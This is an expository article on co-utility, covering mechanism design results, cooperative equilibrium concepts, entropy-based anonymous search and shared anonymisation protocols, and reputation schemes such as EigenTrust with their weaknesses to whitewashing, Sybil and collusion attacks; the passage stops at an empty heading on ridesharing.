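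Co-utile protocols, as first defined, do not require agents to report their preferences, but this does not distinguish them from mechanisms, which need not require this either. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the scientific background to that year's economics prize, gives the definition by Leonid Hurwicz, the field's founder. He defined a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages, which can be prices or votes, and a rule assigns an outcome to every combination of messages.

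The distinction also depends on where one draws the line between the protocol and the game. If the auction is the protocol, it collects reports of valuations. But one can also treat the auction as the game, in which case the protocol can be the single instruction "bid what the object is worth to you", and bidders report nothing to the protocol.

By the revelation principle, avoiding reports does not make new outcomes possible either, provided that someone can run a mechanism that collects them. If a mechanism has an equilibrium in which an agent of type t sends the message m(t), a second mechanism can ask each agent for its type and send the corresponding message on its behalf. An agent that could gain by claiming to be of type t′ in the second mechanism could already have gained by sending m(t′) in the first, so honesty is an equilibrium of the second and leads to the same outcome. Avoiding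 reports does have practical advantages, because agents disclose less and nobody has to collect and process the information.

Hurwicz also proved in 1972 that, in a standard exchange economy with private preferences, no mechanism can simultaneously make honesty a dominant strategy, leave nobody worse off than if they had stayed out, and produce Pareto-optimal outcomes. These requirements closely resemble the three conditions for co-utility, although co-utility requires a less demanding kind of equilibrium. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, later economists extended the impossibility to such equilibria.

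A mechanism devised by Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves shows the difficulty. Suppose a bridge costs 90 and three villagers value it at 50, 40 and 20. The values total 110, so the village builds the bridge. Each villager pays the cost minus the total value the others report, or 30, 20 and 0. Everyone gains 20 and honesty is a dominant strategy, but the payments cover only 50 of the 90, so someone else must pay the remaining 40. A later mechanism balances the budget under a weaker notion of equilibrium, but some people would then prefer not to take part.

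Voluntary participation is especially inefficient in large groups because of free-riding, taking the benefit of others' contributions without contributing. If a public project needs everyone's consent, the probability of funding it can fall towards zero as the group grows, even when everyone knows the project could make them all better off. The Academy suggests that this may partly explain why French villages, which required unanimity, were slower than English ones to enclose fields and drain marshes. The second condition of co-utility, that every agent must gain by taking part, gives each agent a similar veto.

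These results do not rule out co-utility, because they cover wide ranges of private preferences and a protocol may need to work only for a narrow range. Daske and March identify a favourable case in *Efficient incentives with social preferences*, which studies people who care about one another's outcomes. They prove that any group of at least three such people can solve any allocation problem with a mechanism that balances its budget, makes honesty an equilibrium, leaves nobody worse off for taking part and is Pareto-efficient. The proof assumes that utility is linear in money and that each person's private information is independent of the others'.

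Barberà and colleagues point to another favourable case. Suppose three flatmates want the heating at 18, 20 and 24 degrees, and each is less happy the further the temperature is from the one they want. If they choose the median, 20, the one who wants 24 gains nothing by asking for 30, and no two of them can both gain by lying together. Barberà and colleagues say that such rules meet the objectives of co-utility "in a very strong sense".

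They also return to the election in which sincere voting elects all three candidates and leaves every voter worse off than if nobody had won. If all three voters support nobody, no single voter can change the result, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and it is Pareto-optimal. In this sense they regard the voting rule as co-utile. The identical ballots reveal nothing about who likes whom, which reminds them of co-utility's concern with privacy. But sincere voting is an equilibrium too, so the voters still have to settle on the better one. Implementation theory, a branch of mechanism design that Eric Maskin founded, is the study of mechanisms in which every equilibrium is good, whereas co-utility requires only that the equilibrium the protocol recommends be good.

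The clearest remaining difference is that a co-utile protocol needs no one to carry out the outcome if the payoffs already favour cooperation. It only specifies what agents should do in a game they already face, whereas an auction needs an auctioneer to collect the money and hand over the object.

### Games in which interests already agree

The incentive to cooperate is strongest in harmony games, where each agent's selfish choice also leads to the best joint outcome. Suppose two neighbours get 4 each if both help. If only one helps, the helper gets 3 and the other gets 2, and if neither helps, each gets 1. Each neighbour does better by helping, whatever the other does, and both do best when both help. Mutual help is therefore strictly co-utile and, unlike cooperation in the stag hunt, requires no trust.

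Colman and colleagues list twelve basic symmetric two-person games with two strategies each, in which each player ranks the four outcomes from 1 to 4 without ties. If staying out is worth less than any of these outcomes and players do not randomise, six of the twelve games have a strictly co-utile outcome. In three of the six, helping is a dominant strategy. The other three, including the stag hunt, have a second, worse equilibrium.

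Relaxed co-utility is possible in nine of the twelve games, and the three conditions can be met in eleven. The three-condition definition therefore excludes very little as a test of whether a game allows mutually beneficial rules. Among these games, it excludes only the prisoner's dilemma, the problem that makes such rules hard to find.

Co-utility also allows some unattractive rules. One of the twelve games is the snowdrift game, in which two motorists with shovels are stuck in the snow. If one digs, both get home, and each would rather sit in the car while the other digs. One motorist digging alone is a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, since the idle motorist would lose by helping. A protocol in which Bob, one of the motorists, always digs is therefore co-utile, although it makes free-riding part of the protocol. Sharing the work is not co-utile, because either motorist would gain by stopping.

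### Perfect cooperative equilibrium

Some theorists start from the fact that people often cooperate even when cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium. Rong and Halpern (2014) use the traveller's dilemma as an example in *Cooperative Equilibrium*. An airline has damaged two identical suitcases and asks each owner to name a sum from $2 to $100. If the sums are equal, both owners get that amount. If they differ, the owner who named the lower sum gets that sum plus $2, and the other gets the lower sum minus $2.

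If both name $100, one of them can get $101 by naming $99 instead. The same reasoning applies at every step down, so the only equilibrium is for both to name $2. But when researchers asked members of the Game Theory Society to submit strategies, 37 of the 51 who responded chose $90 or more and only 3 chose $2.

Rong and Halpern's alternative is the perfect cooperative equilibrium. In a two-person game, let Bᵢ be the most that agent i can get from any strategy if the other agent responds selfishly to it. An outcome s qualifies if, for both agents,

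uᵢ(s) ≥ Bᵢ.

In the cap game, Rose's selfish response is always to keep her cap. Bill then gets 0 by giving his and 1 by keeping it, so B is 1 for him and, by the same reasoning, for her. Swapping qualifies because it gives them 2 each, but they also qualify, by a smaller margin, if both keep their caps and get 1 each. Rong and Halpern therefore define a maximum version, which selects the outcomes where the smaller of the two margins is as large as possible, in this case the swap.

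Their explanation is that players may expect a selfish move to provoke selfish responses that eventually leave everyone worse off. They acknowledge that a game played only once leaves no time for such responses, and that their equilibrium is more fragile than Nash's. Co-utility does not rely on players holding back from selfish moves, so no rule for the traveller's dilemma is co-utile. The only self-enforcing claim is $2, and both travellers would prefer it if they both claimed $100.

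Every strictly co-utile outcome is a perfect cooperative equilibrium, because it gives each agent its highest possible payoff, which is at least Bᵢ. The table compares the concepts, except the maximum version, using games from the earlier sections.

| Outcome | Nash | Berge | Perfect cooperative | Three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap game: both give | no | yes | yes | no |
| Cap game: both keep | yes | no | yes | no |
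| Stag hunt: both hunt the stag | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Both choose B (1 each, not 2) | yes | yes | no | no |
| Battle of the sexes: always opera | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Router: only Alice cheats | yes | no | no | yes |

The battle of the sexes has no perfect cooperative equilibrium. Each spouse can secure 2 by committing to their own preferred outing, because the other, acting selfishly, will then come along, but they cannot both have 2. If the couple can also have dinner together for 1.5 each, the maximum version selects dinner, because it leaves each spouse half a point short of 2, while either of the other outings leaves one of them a full point short. The three-condition definition leaves the choice open.

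### A solution concept or a design goal

Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues presented co-utility in 2015 as a solution concept, a criterion for picking out the outcomes that rational agents would reach. It adds little as a solution concept, because its three-condition definition combines Nash equilibrium, a strict participation constraint and Pareto optimality, which are all older. Strictly co-utile outcomes are best for everyone, and Rong and Halpern consider it easy to see that any such outcome is a Nash equilibrium. The ban on asking agents for their preferences was more distinctive, but the later definition dropped it.

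Co-utility makes better sense as a design goal, and the researchers have increasingly described it that way. In the 2018 book chapter, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues call it a framework for designing protocols, and on the grant page they aim for "co-utility by-design". If the existing payoffs do not support mutual help, the designer changes them. In the outsourcing protocol of Domingo-Ferrer and Manjón, for example, peers who do computations for others gain reputation when their result matches the majority's and lose reputation otherwise. This approach is mechanism design with the added requirement that the peers run the mechanism themselves.

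The originality of the research therefore has to come from the particular protocols, and each depends on claims about what agents want. For example, submitting a stranger's search query protects a user's privacy only if the query makes the user's search history less revealing, which depends on what the user has searched for before.

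## Help that pays without added rewards: anonymous search and shared anonymisation

The founding paper of 2015 illustrates co-utility with a search network like the one from 2009, in which members submit each other's queries. The search engine's operator can see every query but cannot be sure who wrote it. Private information retrieval, a stricter cryptographic protection, lets a user retrieve an item from a database without revealing to its operator which item it was. Domingo-Ferrer considered most such methods unsuitable for search engines, because the computation grows with the size of the database and the operator has to cooperate.

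An agent with a query, the initiator, can submit it to the search engine or forward it to another agent, the responder. The responder either submits the query and sends back the answer, or declines.

### Entropy as a measure of privacy

Whether a responder gains by helping depends on how it measures privacy. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues use Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If pᵢ is the share of an agent's submitted queries that concern topic i, the entropy of its history in bits is

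H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Entropy is zero if all the queries concern one topic and highest if they are spread evenly, so that no interest stands out.

Suppose Alice has submitted three queries about health and one about football, while Bob has submitted one about health and three about football. Each history has an entropy of 0.811 bits. Alice now has another health query. If she submits it herself, her entropy falls to 0.722. If Bob submits it for her, her entropy stays at 0.811 and his rises to 0.971, because his history now has two health queries and three football queries. Both are better off than if Alice had submitted it herself.

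Carol has the same history as Alice and would also fall to 0.722 by submitting the query, so she declines. With two topics, a responder gains only if it has submitted fewer queries on the query's topic than on the other. Agents therefore need peers whose interests differ from their own. Members of a network who all met on a patients' forum, for example, could do little to hide each other's health queries.

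A user can also stop being willing to help. After submitting two health queries for other people, Bob has three queries on each topic and the maximum entropy of 1 bit. One more query on either topic would lower it to 0.985 bits, so he declines every request until he has to submit a query of his own.

The example works because it groups queries by topic, whereas the definitions in the 2011 and 2015 papers refer only to query frequencies. If every differently worded query counted separately, four queries would give 2 bits and five would give 2.32, so Alice would gain by submitting her own query and would not need Bob.

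Entropy also gives people with the most revealing histories no reason to seek help. If all of Alice's queries had been about health, her entropy would be zero, and another health query would not change it. Under the 2011 rule, agents submit their own queries unless doing so lowers their entropy, so she would submit this one herself.

Rebollo-Monedero, Parra-Arnau and Forné (2011), in *An Information-Theoretic Privacy Criterion for Query Forgery in Information Retrieval*, justify entropy as a rough guide to how common a profile is when nothing is known about the population. A common profile does not conceal anyone's identity, but it may make a user less interesting to an attacker who looks for unusual people. If the population's profile is available, they measure privacy risk by how far a user's apparent profile s diverges from the population's profile p:

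D(s‖p) = Σ sᵢ log₂(sᵢ/pᵢ).

Minimising this risk is equivalent to maximising entropy only if the population's queries are spread evenly across topics. Suppose a quarter of them concern health and three quarters concern football. Bob's history matches the population exactly, so his risk is zero. Submitting Alice's query would raise it to 0.078, so he should decline even though his entropy would also rise. Alice would still want help, because submitting the query herself would raise her risk from 0.792 to 0.961.

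Neither measure distinguishes a sensitive topic from a harmless one. Rebollo-Monedero and colleagues warn that searches about diseases could lead to discriminatory hiring. Bob takes on that risk when he submits Alice's health query, although he is not the one who is ill. Domingo-Ferrer and Gonzalez-Nicolas (2012) acknowledge in *Rational behavior in peer-to-peer profile obfuscation for anonymous keyword search* that both of them may also get worse search results, since profiling lets an engine tailor results to a user's interests.

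Alice may not need Bob, because programs such as TrackMeNot can submit fake queries from her own computer. If she submits her health query together with a fake football query, her history becomes four to two and her entropy rises to 0.918, compared with the 0.811 she keeps with Bob's help. She also gets her answer at once. Bob could likewise submit a fake health query, but the 2015 game leaves out this option. Forwarding keeps Alice's real query from ever appearing under her name, but entropy does not measure this advantage.

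### The 2015 utility formula

Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues add a term for the value of a quick answer. Agent i's utility is

uᵢ = αᵢ · tᵢ(q) · fᵢ(q) + H(Yᵢ),

where q is the query, tᵢ(q) is the time left until the agent would like an answer, and Yᵢ is the collection of queries it has submitted. The factor fᵢ(q) is 1 while the agent still wants another agent to answer its query, and 0 otherwise. The weight αᵢ expresses how much the agent values speed compared with privacy. If the responder takes time T to reply, the initiator ends up with H(Yᵢ) after an answer and αᵢ(tᵢ − T) + H(Yᵢ) after a refusal.

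Alice is therefore better off when Bob refuses, as long as some time remains before her deadline. Suppose α is 0.1 per minute, she has five minutes left and a reply takes one minute. The refusal then adds 0.4 to her utility:

| | Alice | Bob, if asked | Carol, if asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice submits the query | 0.722 | 0.811 | 0.811 |
| The responder submits it | 0.811 | 0.971 | 0.722 |
| The responder declines | 1.211 | 0.811 | 0.811 |

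A refusal is worse than an answer only if it arrives after the deadline, when tᵢ − T is negative.

The initiator does not know whether the responder will accept, and the paper simply assumes that the initiator puts the probability at one half. Forwarding is then worth H(Yᵢ) + αᵢ(tᵢ − T)/2 on average. The printed rule for choosing between forwarding and submitting is garbled, but presumably the initiator takes whichever is worth more. Under that rule, the more an agent values speed, the more it favours forwarding, even though forwarding is slower. Suppose Alice's new query is about football. Submitting it herself would get her an immediate answer and raise her entropy to 0.971. By the formula, forwarding is worth 0.811 + 0.2 = 1.011, so she forwards it.

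Subtracting a cost for waiting would repair the formula. Let w be the cost of waiting for one reply, p the probability that the responder accepts, and d the entropy the initiator would lose by submitting the query. If the initiator submits the query itself after a refusal, forwarding is better than submitting at once when

p · d > w.

For Alice's health query, d is 0.089. If p is one half, she forwards the query when waiting lowers her utility by less than about 0.045 bits. An agent submits its query directly if it is in a greater hurry or if submitting would raise its entropy.

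The value of p should come from the network's membership. If Alice picks a responder at random, p is the share of members who have submitted fewer queries about health than about football. If that share is only one in ten, she should forward the query only if the loss from waiting is less than 0.009 bits. Members whose interests are the most common in the network therefore have the most trouble finding help.

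### Checking the lemma

By the paper's lemma, the protocol is "at least" relaxedly co-utile, meaning that at least one agent gets its highest available utility. According to the proof, it is strictly co-utile when the initiator strictly prefers not to submit the query and the responder strictly prefers to submit it. Alice and Bob fit this description, but by the formula Alice gets her highest available utility, 1.211, only if Bob refuses, so the outcome is not strictly co-utile. It is relaxedly co-utile because Bob gets his maximum by helping.

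If Alice asks Carol instead, Carol declines, and both then have the highest utility available to them. Under the printed formula, this outcome is strictly co-utile even though nobody has helped anyone.

For the remaining cases, the proof relies on a "mixed strategy" that supposedly gives the initiator the highest possible utility. But a mixed strategy is a random choice between actions, and the probability of one half used here is the initiator's belief about the responder. The resulting expected utility is also an average of two outcomes, so it is lower than the better one whenever they differ.

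With a corrected waiting cost w, the protocol is strictly co-utile for Alice and Bob if w is below 0.089, because Alice's utility is 0.811 − w with Bob's help and 0.722 if she submits the query at once. The protocol also meets the three-condition definition, because both agents do better than they would outside the network and neither could do better still in this game. The proof uses a weaker test of participation, which requires only that the agents' utilities be positive. Anyone with a varied search history meets that requirement, inside the network or out. With Carol, forwarding is no longer an equilibrium, since Alice would save w by not asking. The lemma therefore needs to be restricted to pairs whose histories complement each other.

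Even in those pairs, Bob has no incentive to return the answer. The game combines submitting a query and returning the answer into one action, but only submitting the query raises Bob's entropy. A selfish Bob would therefore not return the answer if doing so took any effort. *Self-enforcing protocols via co-utile reputation management* (Domingo-Ferrer, Farràs and colleagues, 2016) later added reputation to anonymous search for cases where the agents' own interests are not enough.

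### From pairs to a network

The 2015 paper extends the protocol to any number of agents by treating the network as a series of separate pairs. Each initiator picks a responder at random, and the two communicate through anonymous channels. Because the responder does not know who the initiator is, it cannot repay past help or hold a grudge, so its decision depends only on the query and its own history.

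For an agent who thinks ahead, the best choice in one round can depend on what he plans to do next. Suppose Bob has submitted two queries on each topic when a health query arrives. Looking only at this round, he would decline, because accepting would lower his entropy from 1 to 0.971. But if he is about to look up a football score, he should accept, because the two queries together would give him three on each topic and he could submit his own without waiting for anyone.

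Much of the protection comes from the anonymous channels. In the 2011 version, which does not assume them, the responder always learns who wrote the query. An initiator therefore spreads repeated requests for the same query as evenly as possible among its peers, and submits the query directly after enough refusals. Anonymous channels hide the sender's name, but not any clues in the query's text. With such a channel, Alice might not need Bob, since she could use it to send her query to the search engine. She would still have a reason to ask him if the engine blocked anonymous traffic.

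Swanson and Stinson (2011), in *Extended Combinatorial Constructions for Peer-to-peer User-Private Information Retrieval*, examine a related design in which members leave encrypted queries in shared storage spaces. They call queries "linked" if their subject suggests that one person wrote them all, such as a series of searches on an obscure topic. Linked queries can expose a member who never submits their own, because if everyone else in the network eventually submits one of the series, the remaining member is probably the author. Alice risks the same exposure under the entropy rule, because she leaves her health queries to others.

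As a remedy for networks with shared storage, *Linear spaces and transversal designs* (2012) proposes that members submit a fixed share of their own queries. For example, a member that uses four storage spaces, each shared with three different people, has twelve neighbours. The paper concludes that this member should submit one in thirteen of its own queries, so that all thirteen people submit them equally often. This hides the author of the queries better, but it can require a member to lower its own entropy, which a selfish agent would refuse to do under the 2011 rule.

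According to *Improved User-Private Information Retrieval via Finite Geometry* (2017), choosing the submitting member at random is enough to protect a query's author from outside observers. But perfect privacy from other members is generally impossible, because the storage space where a query appears already narrows down who wrote it. Swanson and Stinson also assume that the database does not watch the traffic between members or collude with any of them. A search engine could break that assumption by joining the network under a false name.

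### Anonymising records together

The Tarragona group found a second case of help without added rewards in surveys. Even after names are deleted from survey data, someone who knows a respondent's age, town and job may be able to find that person's record. A common safeguard is k-anonymity, which requires at least k records to share each combination of such details. An attacker who knows only those details then has a probability of at most 1/k of picking the right record.

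Normally a data collector receives the original answers and makes them less precise before publishing them. Respondents who distrust the collector may lie or refuse to answer. They could blur their own answers instead, but they cannot tell how much blurring they need without seeing other people's data. In the Tarragona scheme, respondents work out a suitable level of detail together, and the collector receives only the blurred answers.

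Suppose three people in a village, aged 34, 36 and 39, all give their age as 30–39, and nobody else in the dataset matches them. An attacker looking for the 36-year-old has a one in three chance of picking the right record. If the 34-year-old gives an exact age instead, the attacker can identify that record with certainty, and the risk for each of the others rises to one half. So giving the age band protects the person who gives it as well as the other two.

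This explains why respondents blur their ages, but not why they give truthful information at all. For that, the scheme assumes that every respondent wants an accurate dataset, which may not be enough. Suppose being identified would cost a respondent L, and adding their own truthful record makes the dataset more valuable to them by b. If respondents can stay out and still read the results, taking part pays only when

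b > L/k.

With L = 1 and b = 0.01, each group would need more than 100 people. One record makes little difference to a large survey, so a selfish respondent may want an accurate dataset but leave others to supply the data. Someone required to answer can also give the correct age band and a false income. The other two group members remain just as well hidden, and the liar's real income stays private.

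Sharing an age band does not always protect people either. If all three villagers report the same illness, an attacker learns what each of them has without working out whose record is whose. Rebollo-Monedero and colleagues mention this kind of weakness in k-anonymity. More recently, Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025) found in *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* that problems in the definitions of the main privacy models, including k-anonymity, may leave people inadequately protected.

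Anonymising records of people's movements presents a different incentive problem. In *Decentralized k-anonymization of trajectories via privacy-preserving tit-for-tat*, each person combines a completed journey with k − 1 similar journeys obtained from strangers. A selfish person would like to receive journeys without sending any, because receiving a journey protects the recipient while sending one protects somebody else. The protocol therefore uses a tit-for-tat exchange, in which people send journeys in order to receive them.

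### Conditions for help without added rewards

Agents need no added reward for helping if they can get a benefit for themselves only through an act that also benefits someone else. Reporting an age band meets this condition when the alternative is reporting an exact age. Submitting a stranger's query meets it only if fake queries are unavailable or less effective.

Helping must also be more attractive than staying out. Domingo-Ferrer gives the example of cars that warn each other about icy roads. The more cars send the same warning, the harder it is to tell which drivers were there. But a driver who sends no warning reveals nothing, so privacy alone is no reason to send one. Drivers must also care about road safety or want to receive warnings in return.

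The agents also need suitable partners. Bob can help Alice because their interests differ, while the villagers can hide together because their ages are similar. Finding a suitable partner may reduce their privacy, because Carol has to read Alice's query before she can decline it, and the villagers need some way to discover that their ages are close.

Finally, the designer has to be right about what the agents want. The 2015 protocol assumes that they value an evenly spread search history. If Bob just doesn't want a search engine to associate him with an illness, the rise from 0.811 to 0.971 bits gives him no reason to help Alice.

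## Reputation as an added reason to help

When agents have no reason of their own to help, a designer can give them one. Carol declined to submit Alice's health query because it would have lowered her entropy by 0.089 bits, but she would accept for a reward she valued more than that loss. Bob would return the answer for a reward that outweighed his effort. The Tarragona group calls this incentive-based co-utility, and the incentive is usually reputation, recorded as a public score. In their 2016 paper on reputation, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues concede that no designer can guarantee a self-enforcing protocol for every type of agent behaviour, so they study how reputation can make a protocol self-enforcing when it otherwise would not be.

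*Incentive Mechanisms in Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Ihle, Trautwein and colleagues, 2023) analyses 105 research papers and sorts rewards into money, reputation and services. Domingo-Ferrer and Manjón prefer reputation to payments because payments need infrastructure that may be missing or centralised. They suggest periodically converting reputation into payments if peers find it too hard to earn.

### Making cooperation the dominant strategy

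In the cap game, keeping one's cap is a dominant strategy. Suppose that anyone who keeps a cap now also loses reputation worth r. With r = 1.5 the payoffs, Bill's first, become:

| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives** | 2, 2 | 0, 1.5 |
| **Bill keeps** | 1.5, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 |

If Rose gives, Bill gets 2 by giving and 3 − r by keeping. If she keeps, he gets 0 by giving and 1 − r by keeping. When r is above 1, giving is better in both cases, so it is the dominant strategy. The swap also gives both people the highest payoff in the table, and it is better than staying out, which gives each of them 1. It therefore satisfies all three definitions of co-utility, including the strict one.

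The penalty r can't be too large, because people who give are sometimes penalized by mistake. Let d be the probability that someone who keeps a cap gets a bad mark, and e the probability that someone who gives one gets a bad mark. Giving is dominant when (d − e)r > 1. If both people give, each gets 2 − er on average, which is better than staying out only if er < 1. Both conditions can hold only if d is more than twice e. With d = 0.8 and e = 0.05, r can be anything from about 1.3 to 20.

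### Where the penalty comes from

A bad score hurts only if later partners act on it. Suppose Bill and Rose meet repeatedly to swap new caps, and cheating ends cooperation for good, as it did for the two internet users sharing a router. If Bill cheats, he gains 1 at once and loses 1 in each later round. If δ is again the probability that another round follows, the expected number of later rounds is

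δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ).

This is the size of r in the repeated game. It reaches 1 when δ is one half, the same threshold as before.

Reputation extends this to strangers. Suppose Bill meets someone new in every round, and each new person sees his record with probability v. After he has cheated once, those who see the record keep their caps and he gets 1. The others give him theirs and he gets 3. His average payoff in later rounds is therefore 3 − 2v, and honesty is at least as good as cheating when

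2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + (3 − 2v)δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to vδ ≥ 1/2. If three people in four see the record, δ must be at least two thirds. If fewer than half see it, cheating pays however long the game lasts.

Reputation is a weak incentive for an agent who is about to leave the network and has little to lose. An agent with a good record from small transactions may also decide that a single large fraud is worth losing it. The record also has to distinguish cheating from a justified refusal to help a cheat, or agents who punish cheats would lose reputation.

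### How EigenTrust computes scores

The Tarragona group built on EigenTrust, an algorithm that Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published in 2003 in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*. The algorithm was designed for file-sharing networks, where malicious peers answered searches with fake or damaged files. Every peer rates the peers it has downloaded from, and the algorithm combines the ratings into one global score for each peer.

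Peer i's local rating of peer j is the number of satisfactory downloads minus the number of unsatisfactory ones:

sᵢⱼ = sat(i, j) − unsat(i, j).

The algorithm then replaces negative ratings with zero and divides each rating by the sum of all the ratings that peer i has given:

cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(sᵢₖ, 0).

Each peer's normalised ratings now add up to 1, so nobody can gain influence by handing out enormous ratings. Suppose Alice rates Bob 3 and Carol 1. Bob rates Alice 4 and Carol −3, because most of Carol's files were damaged, and Carol rates both of the others 1. The normalised ratings are:

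| Rater | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | – | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| **Bob** | 1 | – | 0 |
| **Carol** | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |

To get a global score, the algorithm weights each rating by the rater's own score. If C is the matrix of normalised ratings and t the list of scores, each round replaces t with Cᵀt. Suppose all three peers start at 1/3. After one round, Alice has 1/2, made up of 1/3 from Bob and 1/6 from Carol, while Bob has 5/12 and Carol has 1/12. Further rounds bring the scores towards 8/17, 7/17 and 2/17 (about 0.47, 0.41 and 0.12), which another round would leave unchanged. Mathematicians call such a list an eigenvector, which gives the algorithm its name. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, Kamvar and colleagues found that the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

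This version is vulnerable to groups whose members trust only each other. Suppose Alice gives all her trust to Bob, and Bob gives 90% of his to Alice and 10% to Dave, who once sent him a good file. Dave and his accomplice Erin give all their trust to each other. In every round some trust flows to Dave and Erin, and none flows back, so they eventually hold all of it.

EigenTrust deals with this by sending a fixed share a of the trust in each round to a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's founders:

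t ← (1 − a)Cᵀt + a·p,

where p divides that share among them. If Alice is the only pre-trusted peer and a is 0.2, Dave and Erin end up with about 15% of the trust between them. Kamvar and colleagues consider pre-trusted peers essential, and warn that none of them may belong to a malicious group.

In the EigenTrust simulations, peers chose download sources at random, with probability proportional to each source's score. If they had always chosen the highest-scoring peer, that peer would have served almost every request it could answer. When 40% of peers belonged to a group that served only fake files and praised its own members, about 87% of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Much of that 10% came from honest users' mistakes, which the simulation set at 5% of their uploads.

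These simulations compare fixed types of behaviour, so they don't show that a selfish peer would rate others honestly. In the three-peer example, Alice gains by rating dishonestly. If she withholds the praise Carol deserves, all her trust goes to Bob, who returns all of his to her, and her score rises from 0.47 to 0.5. More generally, peers can gain by favouring those who rate them well. There is some evidence of such favouritism on real platforms. *Excess reciprocity distorts reputation in online social networks* (Livan, Caccioli and Aste, 2017) found far more mutual rating than the general level of agreement between users would explain.

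### The co-utile version

Peers cannot safely compute their own scores, so EigenTrust assigns each peer several "score managers". A hash function turns the peer's identifier into practically unpredictable positions in the network. The peers responsible for those positions compute the score separately, and a majority vote settles disagreements.

The 2016 adaptation keeps this approach and extends it to other kinds of interaction. It mainly adds the claim that selfish peers will do the work honestly. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues call the result a "virtuous circle", in which a self-enforcing reputation system can make other protocols self-enforcing too.

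In their later, simplified version, Domingo-Ferrer and Manjón call the managers accountability managers and explain why they would compute scores correctly. Peers interact repeatedly, so a manager may later need a reliable network for its own requests and therefore wants the scores to be correct. Managers are also assigned at random, so a manager is unlikely to have a personal interest in the peer whose score it computes. New peers start at zero and have to earn a reputation by helping.

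A manager's interest in a reliable network gives it only a weak reason to compute scores. Suppose a peer has three managers and the other two are each right 95% of the time. The third manager's answer matters only when the other two disagree, which happens less than one time in ten. Even then, it affects only one peer's score, and the manager may never interact with that peer. If computing the score takes effort, a selfish manager would rather leave it to the others, which is the same free-riding that reputation was meant to prevent.

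Domingo-Ferrer and Manjón acknowledge that a majority of peers can be rational without being honest. They suggest an optional rule under which peers give a reputation of zero to managers who disagree with the majority. The rule gives managers a reason to match one another. It is an equilibrium for all of them to compute honestly, but it is also an equilibrium for all of them to report the same wrong number, and a lazy manager who can see another's answer can copy it. The virtuous circle therefore depends on the managers already expecting honesty from one another.

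### Attacks on reputation

Whitewashing means abandoning a bad reputation and returning under a new name. Starting newcomers at zero removes the advantage if a score of zero is bad enough. Suppose a newcomer to the cap game must first give a cap to an established member who keeps theirs. An established member who cheats and then changes names gets 3 in one round and 0 in the next, instead of 2 in both. This gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in the next, so whitewashing brings no benefit if 2δ is at least 1. The drawback is that honest newcomers must also give a cap and get none in return.

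A minimum reputation of zero also weakens deterrence for peers with the lowest reputations. Kamvar and colleagues note that their normalised ratings are the same for a peer with whom someone has had bad experiences and a peer they have never met. Newcomers have no reputation to lose, so only the hope of earning one deters them from cheating immediately.

In a Sybil attack, one person creates many false identities. EigenTrust gives little weight to their praise for each other while their scores are near zero, but it reserves a 10% chance of selection for peers with a score of zero so that newcomers can prove themselves. An attacker can exploit this with thousands of identities that each send one fake file and then disappear. If 10 honest newcomers and 990 false ones all answer a request, each honest newcomer has a 0.01% chance of serving it, compared with 1% if the false ones were absent.

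Kamvar and colleagues propose making new identities harder to create, for example by requiring users to read distorted text in an image. Software can now read such text, so a network would need another barrier, such as a deposit. The deposit must exceed what an attacker can gain from one false identity but be low enough for honest newcomers to pay. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues rely on the zero starting score to make Sybil attacks unattractive in their federated learning protocol. This assumes the attacker wants reputation, but someone who only wants to do damage may not.

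False names can also help an attacker choose its managers. In Domingo-Ferrer and Manjón's design, a peer's pseudonym is a hash of its real identity and a random number that only the peer knows. Other peers cannot check that the number is random. If 1% of the network's members are a peer's friends and each peer has three managers, about one pseudonym in 3,400 gives the peer at least two friends as managers. A computer can try that many numbers almost instantly. To prevent this, the network would have to take part in choosing the number.

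Slander means giving someone an undeservedly bad rating. EigenTrust limits the harm by ignoring negative balances, so a slanderer can withhold its own trust but cannot cancel anyone else's. If Carol falsely gives Bob a bad rating, his score falls from 0.41 to 0.375. Her own score rises from 0.118 to 0.125, because her trust now goes to Alice, the only peer who trusts her, so Carol still has a reason to slander Bob. The federated learning protocol instead prevents the manager that judges each contribution from knowing who made it. This works only if the contribution itself does not identify its author.

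Colluding peers can do more damage if some of them behave well. In one of the simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, malicious peers sent good files half the time, which raised the share of fake downloads to 28%. In another, "spies" sent only good files and passed the trust they earned to accomplices who sent only fake ones. For the same number of good uploads, this produced about twice as many fake downloads as when every malicious peer sent both good and fake files. The spies could keep doing this indefinitely because they never sent a fake file themselves.

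A patient attacker acting alone can have a better reputation than an honest but careless user. After a hundred uploads, an attacker who sent 99 good files and one virus has a balance of 98, while an honest user whose files are faulty 5% of the time has a balance of 90. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that EigenTrust does not stop such an attacker.

Collusion can also corrupt the calculation of the scores. Kamvar and colleagues report that EigenTrust remains effective even when malicious peers make up 70% of the network, but the simulations assume that the scores are computed correctly. They say that a group with more than 40% of the peers could influence the scores. With three managers per peer, smaller groups could influence some of them. If 10% of peers collude, about 3% of peers have a dishonest majority among their managers, and if 40% collude, 35% do.

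The simplified co-utile version also lacks the protection of pre-trusted peers, because its formula has no term for them, so Dave and Erin's trick works again. Pre-trusted peers are awkward in a design meant to do without authorities, since someone has to choose them. But the simplified formula multiplies existing scores, so if every peer started at zero, all scores would stay at zero. Some peers must therefore start with a positive score, and choosing them is again a matter of trust.

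### Ridesharing and other applications

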